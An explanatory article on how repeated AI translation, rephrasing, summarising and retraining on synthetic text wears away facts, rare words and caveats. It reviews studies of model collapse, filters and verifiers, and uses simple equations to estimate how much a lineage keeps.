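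Rounds through French, German and Dutch did the least damage, and rounds through Thai did the most. For the news articles, the average slope of Llama's score was −0.004 per round through French and −0.018 through Thai. Mistral 7B's slopes were −0.007 through French and −0.038 through Thai. These slopes are useful for ranking the languages, but they can't be average losses over the whole chain, because a hundred rounds at 0.038 would take 3.8 off a score that cannot exceed 1.

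In the hardest chains, nearly all the loss came early. When each round went through French and Thai, with a randomly chosen model for each translation, the score was 0.063 after ten rounds and 0.04 after 100. With Chinese and German added, it was 0.054 after ten rounds. Mohamed and colleagues take this as evidence that more complex chains distort more. But a round with four intermediate languages needs five translations instead of three, so the loss per translation may be no greater.

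The researchers also had models rephrase 30 news articles 100 times and told them to preserve the full meaning. Accuracy fell more steadily than in translation and had not clearly levelled off by the end. In the translation chains, stricter instructions and lower temperatures helped. At a temperature near zero, accuracy slipped during the first two rounds through French and then held steady.

The score depends only on claims still in the text, so a rewrite could lose every caveat and still score 1. The models had seven to nine billion parameters, and current models may well do better.

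### When the wording settles and when it keeps moving

A text can also stop changing when it is rewritten repeatedly. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) took the first sentence of 150 documents from each of the same three collections and had models rephrase each one 50 times. Each call contained only the instructions and the previous version, so the process is a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one.

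With greedy decoding, a model almost always rewrites the same sentence the same way, so a chain of rewrites loops once a sentence recurs. Qwen2.5 7B turned "We begin with a prologue" into "We start with a prologue", then back again, and kept alternating. Most greedy chains entered a loop like this within a few steps.

The wording kept changing when GPT-4o mini sampled at a temperature of 0.7. It produced an average of 24 to 31 distinct sentences over 50 rounds, depending on the collection, and 104 to 163 over 500. In the last 50 of those 500 rounds, 66% to 76% of the chains still produced a sentence that had not appeared before, and only 5% to 11% had narrowed to three versions or fewer.

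The number of distinct sentences measures only variation in wording, so neither pattern shows whether the meaning stayed the same. A chain can lose the "may" and end up repeating "Naps reduce medication errors", or it can produce 100 different sentences that all keep the "may".

A small calculation shows where hedges could end up. Suppose a model drops the hedge from 20% of the hedged sentences it rewrites, and adds one to 2% of the unhedged ones. If h is the probability that the current version has a hedge, the next value is

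0.8h + 0.02(1 − h)

This settles at 0.02/0.22, or about 9%, whether or not the source had a hedge. After enough rounds, the level of certainty depends on the model's habits rather than the source. These rates are invented, but in the five-step chains that Belem and colleagues ran, radiology sentences that had become more certain rarely returned to their original level.

The simplest protection is to rewrite from the original source each time. SynPro did this in all three of its rounds, so every rewrite in its training set was made directly from an original page.

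### How repeated training loses rare things

Geng and colleagues distinguish their chains from model collapse, which involves changes to the weights. The best-known study of collapse, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), describes two stages. Early on, models lose information about rare content. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually has much less variety.

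Rare content can disappear even if every model learns perfectly. Suppose a model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly and writes M texts for its successor. If a share q of its output contains some rare item, the probability that none of the M texts contains it is

(1 − q)ᴹ

If an item appears on average once in every M texts, a sample of M texts has about a 37% chance of missing it. If the next model trains only on that sample, it cannot learn the item, and the loss is permanent. Shumailov and colleagues call this statistical error. Two other kinds of error can add to it. A model may be unable to represent the data fully, and training may not find the best weights.

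To test this on a language model, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote continuations of the training passages, and they trained the next generation on those continuations, repeating the process for each generation. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations did worse, although they still learned part of the task. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, the decline was minor.

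The errors included invented claims as well as lost information. Given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, a model trained on the first model's output wrote about a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires.

### Keeping the earlier data

In the main version of that experiment, each generation's text replaced all the earlier text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not occur if synthetic data are added to the real data instead of replacing them.

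A simple example shows why this makes such a difference. Someone estimates an average from n measurements, generates n new numbers around the estimate, calculates a new average from those, and repeats. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, show that if the spread of the numbers is 1, the expected squared error after T estimates is

T/n

so it grows without limit. If all the earlier numbers stay in the pool, each new batch has a smaller influence than the last, and the error becomes

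(1/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/T²)

This never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, divided by n. After ten estimates, the error is 10/n with replacement and 1.55/n with accumulation.

*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that even when the error is bounded, a model trained on a growing pile of synthetic data can still end up worse than one trained only on the real data. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that keeping all the data prevents collapse under standard assumptions, even as the share of real data shrinks toward zero. It also constructs artificial cases in which collapse happens very quickly even though all the data is kept.

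Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one of their examples, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, but *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, which Schaeffer co-wrote, did not, because the error had stopped rising.

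Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, above all that developers delete their old data after each generation. This seems right for large developers, who have strong reasons to keep good human text, but less clearly so for a company that saves only summaries of its documents or an assistant that overwrites its own notes.

Two of the eight definitions of model collapse closely match the faults in summaries. One is the loss of rare data, which could include caveats and minority views. The other is the appearance of content that the real data don't support. Schaeffer and colleagues dismiss many of the fears about collapse but say the threat to rare data is real.

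### Models that learn from each other

Text on the web comes from many models, so a model trained on it usually learns from the output of more than one earlier model. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (*What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' generated*, 2025) fine-tuned three copies of a 350-million-parameter model, each on its own set of science or mathematics questions. The models then trained for 15 generations on mixtures of original data and text from all three.

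When models wrote half of each training mixture, each model improved at the others' subjects. One model's loss on a subject it had not trained on directly fell from about 3 to about 2, the level of the model that had. But the models also became more alike. Vu and colleagues call this a first look at possible outcomes and say researchers still need to find out how alike such exchanges make models in practice.

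If models do learn from each other in this way, one lineage could relearn a lost fact from another that had kept it. But as the models converge, it becomes less likely that another one still has the fact. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) concludes from a mathematical analysis that synthetic data need not cause collapse, and that the danger comes from unstable sources. A model can train entirely on another model's text without collapsing if that other model stays anchored to stable sources.

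### An equation for what a lineage keeps

The remedies so far assume a supply of real data and a world that stays the same. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) drops both assumptions and borrows from research on how human groups pass on skills. In that research, groups lose knowledge when they copy it imperfectly, or when they copy it perfectly but it is no longer true.

Le combines the two in one equation. Let qₜ be the share of some set of words or facts that generation t holds. Then

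qₜ₊₁ = φ + (1 − φ) σ (1 − u) qₜ

Here φ (phi) is the probability that fresh human text supplies an item to the next generation. If it doesn't (probability 1 − φ), the next generation can still get the item from the previous model's text. The previous model must have the item (probability q), copying must preserve it (probability σ, or sigma), and it must still be true (probability 1 − u, where u is the rate at which facts change).

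Over many generations, the share settles at

q* = φ / (1 − (1 − φ) σ (1 − u))

Without fresh data, φ is 0 and the lineage eventually loses everything unless copying is perfect and nothing changes.

φ does not equal the share of fresh text. A word that occurs once in 10,000 has a 26% chance of appearing in 3,000 fresh words, 59% in 9,000 and 78% in 15,000. The first few thousand fresh words therefore help more than the same number added later.

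### Rare words in a fixed world

Le first tested how words disappear when the world does not change, using *On the Origin of Species*. Le used a trigram model, which predicts each word mainly from the two before it. Every generation trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks, some fresh from the book and the rest written by the previous model. Rare words were those outside the 1,000 most frequent. The table shows how many rare words were in the training text after 12 generations, as a share of the number at the start.

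| Training text | Rare words after 12 generations | Fresh text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 0.20 | – |
| 10% fresh | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| 30% fresh | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 50% fresh | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| All earlier data kept | 1.00 | – |

With 10% fresh text, the lineage kept far more rare words than the fresh text supplied in any one generation, because copying preserved many from earlier generations. The shares left after 12 generations with *Moby-Dick* were within 0.02 of those with Darwin's book.

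To predict the loss of words, Le replaced the model with random draws from the previous text's word counts. He did not use the equation with a fixed σ because a word's chance of surviving depends on how many copies of it the text contains. The prediction needed no fitting and was within 0.03 of the true share at every generation, so chance in sampling explains nearly all the loss for such a simple model.

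Le repeated the test with OPT-125m and Wikipedia text over ten generations, starting each generation from the original pretrained weights. With synthetic text only, the lineage kept 59% of its rare words, and its perplexity on human text rose from 47 to 102. With 10% fresh text, it kept 69% of its rare words and perplexity levelled off at 68. These figures were 81% and 56 with 30% fresh text, and 89% and 52 with 50%.

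Random draws would have left only 33% of the rare words in the purely synthetic lineage. Le argues that more survived because the pretrained weights supply words the training text has lost. A model trained from scratch on synthetic text would not have that source.

### Facts that go out of date

To test the rest of the equation, Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities. Each person moved with probability u between generations. Fresh human text gave people's current cities, and the previous model wrote the rest of the training text. The table shows results with 30% fresh text, averaged over generations 6 to 10. Each generation started from the pretrained weights in "restart" lineages and from the previous generation's weights in "inherit" lineages.

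| Share of people who move each generation | Restart: correct | Restart: outdated | Inherit: correct | Inherit: outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% |

A lineage trained only on fresh text got between 52% and 55% right at every rate of change, and at most 3% of its answers were outdated.

Inherited weights helped greatly while nothing changed, because each generation added to what the last had learned. They also preserved old addresses, so the advantage shrank as people moved more often. SEAL's repeated updates resemble the inherit design in this respect. The benefit did not extend to abstracts of research papers, where the inherit lineages got steadily worse at predicting rare words while the restart lineages levelled off.

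Le estimated φ and σ from the restart lineages in which nobody moved, then used the equation to predict the others. The predicted accuracy was off by 0.023 on average for people mentioned a few times and by 0.009 for people mentioned about once. The method failed for the most frequently mentioned people because the models hardly forgot their cities, leaving too little loss to estimate φ and σ. It also described the inherit lineages poorly.

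New topics did far less harm than changed facts. When Le replaced the research abstracts with later ones at every generation, performance changed little, because new text rarely makes older text false. This suggests that the worst claims to copy in summaries are those that soon go out of date, such as current treatment guidelines.

### Applying the equation to caveats

If copying preserves 80% of caveats in each generation (σ = 0.8) and none becomes outdated (u = 0), a lineage would keep the share shown in the table.

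| Generation | No fresh supply (φ = 0) | φ = 0.1 | φ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Eventually | 0 | 0.36 | 0.77 |

This is only an illustration. Le's tests covered words and facts, not caveats, and the value of 0.8 is an assumption.

New human text counts as fresh supply only if it repeats the caveat, and nobody is likely to write again that the invented nap study covered 84 nurses at one hospital. For a caveat like that, φ is close to 0 unless the developer keeps the original document, no matter how much other human text the training set contains.

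Summarising also adds a kind of error that Le's sampling experiments don't include. Random sampling can remove a particular hedged claim, but it is just as likely to remove an unhedged one, so the share of hedged claims in a large corpus barely changes. A summariser that drops hedges more often than it adds them lowers that share each time it is applied.

Xu and colleagues find a similar contrast in their statistical models, where preventing collapse requires the amount of synthetic data to grow with each generation, and to grow faster when the estimates are biased. But in summarising, the bias comes from the writer's habits, so more summaries would repeat it.

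Keeping all earlier text in the training set would slow the loss of hedges without stopping it. Suppose that each generation adds a batch of summaries the same size as the original corpus, that a model hedges as often as its training text does, and that summarising then drops a fifth of the hedges. If each batch replaces the last, the rate of hedging after ten batches is 11% of the original rate (0.8¹⁰). If all the text is kept, the rate is still 66% of the original after ten batches. It continues to fall slowly because the original hedges, though all still present, make up a shrinking share of the training text about each finding.

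Limiting how much weight the summaries get in training and keeping the sources would help. A developer could also summarise the original documents again for each generation, which would stop the error from compounding.

### Why choosing plausible text can speed up the loss

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes, so Le also tested filters. In each generation, the trigram model wrote twice as much text as needed and a filter kept half. No generation received fresh text. The last column shows the factor by which perplexity on human text had risen after 12 generations.

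| Rule for keeping text | Rare words left | Growth in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.20 | 7.7 |
| A random half | 0.20 | 7.7 |
| Most likely according to the model that wrote it | 0.24 | 7.9 |
| Most likely according to a reference model | 0.02 | 11.2 |
| Closest match to word sequences in human text | 0.03 | 107.5 |
| Most rare words | 0.56 | 12.3 |

The filter kept the sentences that the reference model, trained on human text, rated most likely. This may remove nonsense, but it also tends to remove rare words, because a sentence with a rare word is less likely than a similar sentence with a common one. The next model is then trained on fewer rare words and writes fewer, and the filter removes some of those as well.

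Le compares this to conformist copying, in which people copy whatever most others do. Suppose 10% of comments on a plan object to it, and a filter is half as likely to keep an objection as a supporting comment. If the next model reproduces the proportions it sees, objections fall to about 5% after one round, 3% after two and 1% after three. A filter can have this effect just by scoring familiar wording more highly, without any rule about opinions. This would compound any bias against minority views already in the summaries.

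Favouring rare words is not a good remedy either. A filter that did this kept more of them but raised perplexity more than using no filter did, since many unusual sentences are unusual because they contain mistakes.

Keeping the half of its output that OPT-125m rated most likely left 5% of the rare words after ten generations, compared with 57% for a random half. The output was also less varied, with 267 distinct three-word sequences per 1,000 words instead of 940. The effect may differ in size in practice, because these are small models and developers use quality classifiers that consider more than likelihood.

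Low temperatures and narrow sampling can also filter out rare events from generated text, which then becomes the next training set, according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026). In the translation chains, however, low temperatures preserved more facts. Both findings can hold because a translator has one correct meaning to preserve, so an unlikely word is often an error. A model that writes a training set has to reproduce a range of content, including the unlikely parts. A developer who summarises documents for training wants both accuracy and range, which no single temperature is sure to provide.

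Developers may become able to spot such losses early. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) aims to forecast the chance that a model's coverage of a rare group will fall below a chosen share of its original level within a set number of rounds. With such a forecast, a developer could add data before the group disappeared.

### Checks that bring in outside information

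Unlike a plausibility filter, a verifier checks the text against something outside the loop. A program can run generated code, a proof checker can test a proof, and a summary can be compared with its source. "Naps reduce medication errors" may be more plausible than "Naps may reduce medication errors", so a likelihood filter would tend to prefer it. Comparing it with the original article would show that the hedge was missing.

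Le did not test verifiers but cites studies in which they helped, one of which found that a verifier can improve a model only up to the verifier's own level. That limit applies to summaries as well. A judge that misses lost hedges, as SynPro's might, would let the same error through in every generation. A reward model that scores answers without access to the source is closer to a plausibility filter, even if developers use it to improve quality.

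Someone also has to produce the fresh information. Le models a population in which people either find out a fact themselves at a cost c or ask a language model at almost no cost. What they write then trains the next model. A correct answer is worth 1, so finding out is worth 1 − c and asking is worth the model's accuracy. If accuracy is above 1 − c, more people ask and fewer contribute new knowledge, so accuracy falls until it reaches 1 − c and the two options are equally good.

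When the effort of doing research is set at 0.3, the model's accuracy settles at 70%. People then end up no better off than without the model if research takes everyone the same effort, but if the effort varies, those who find research hardest still gain.

The result changes if people can easily check an answer and look the fact up themselves when it is wrong. With a checking cost of 0.05, the average payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.93, because the text people write is then correct. Nobody has tested this theoretical result with real users, but it gives a practical reason to publish summaries with links to their sources. A reader can then restore a lost caveat before repeating the claim, and the next model can learn the caveat from what that reader writes.
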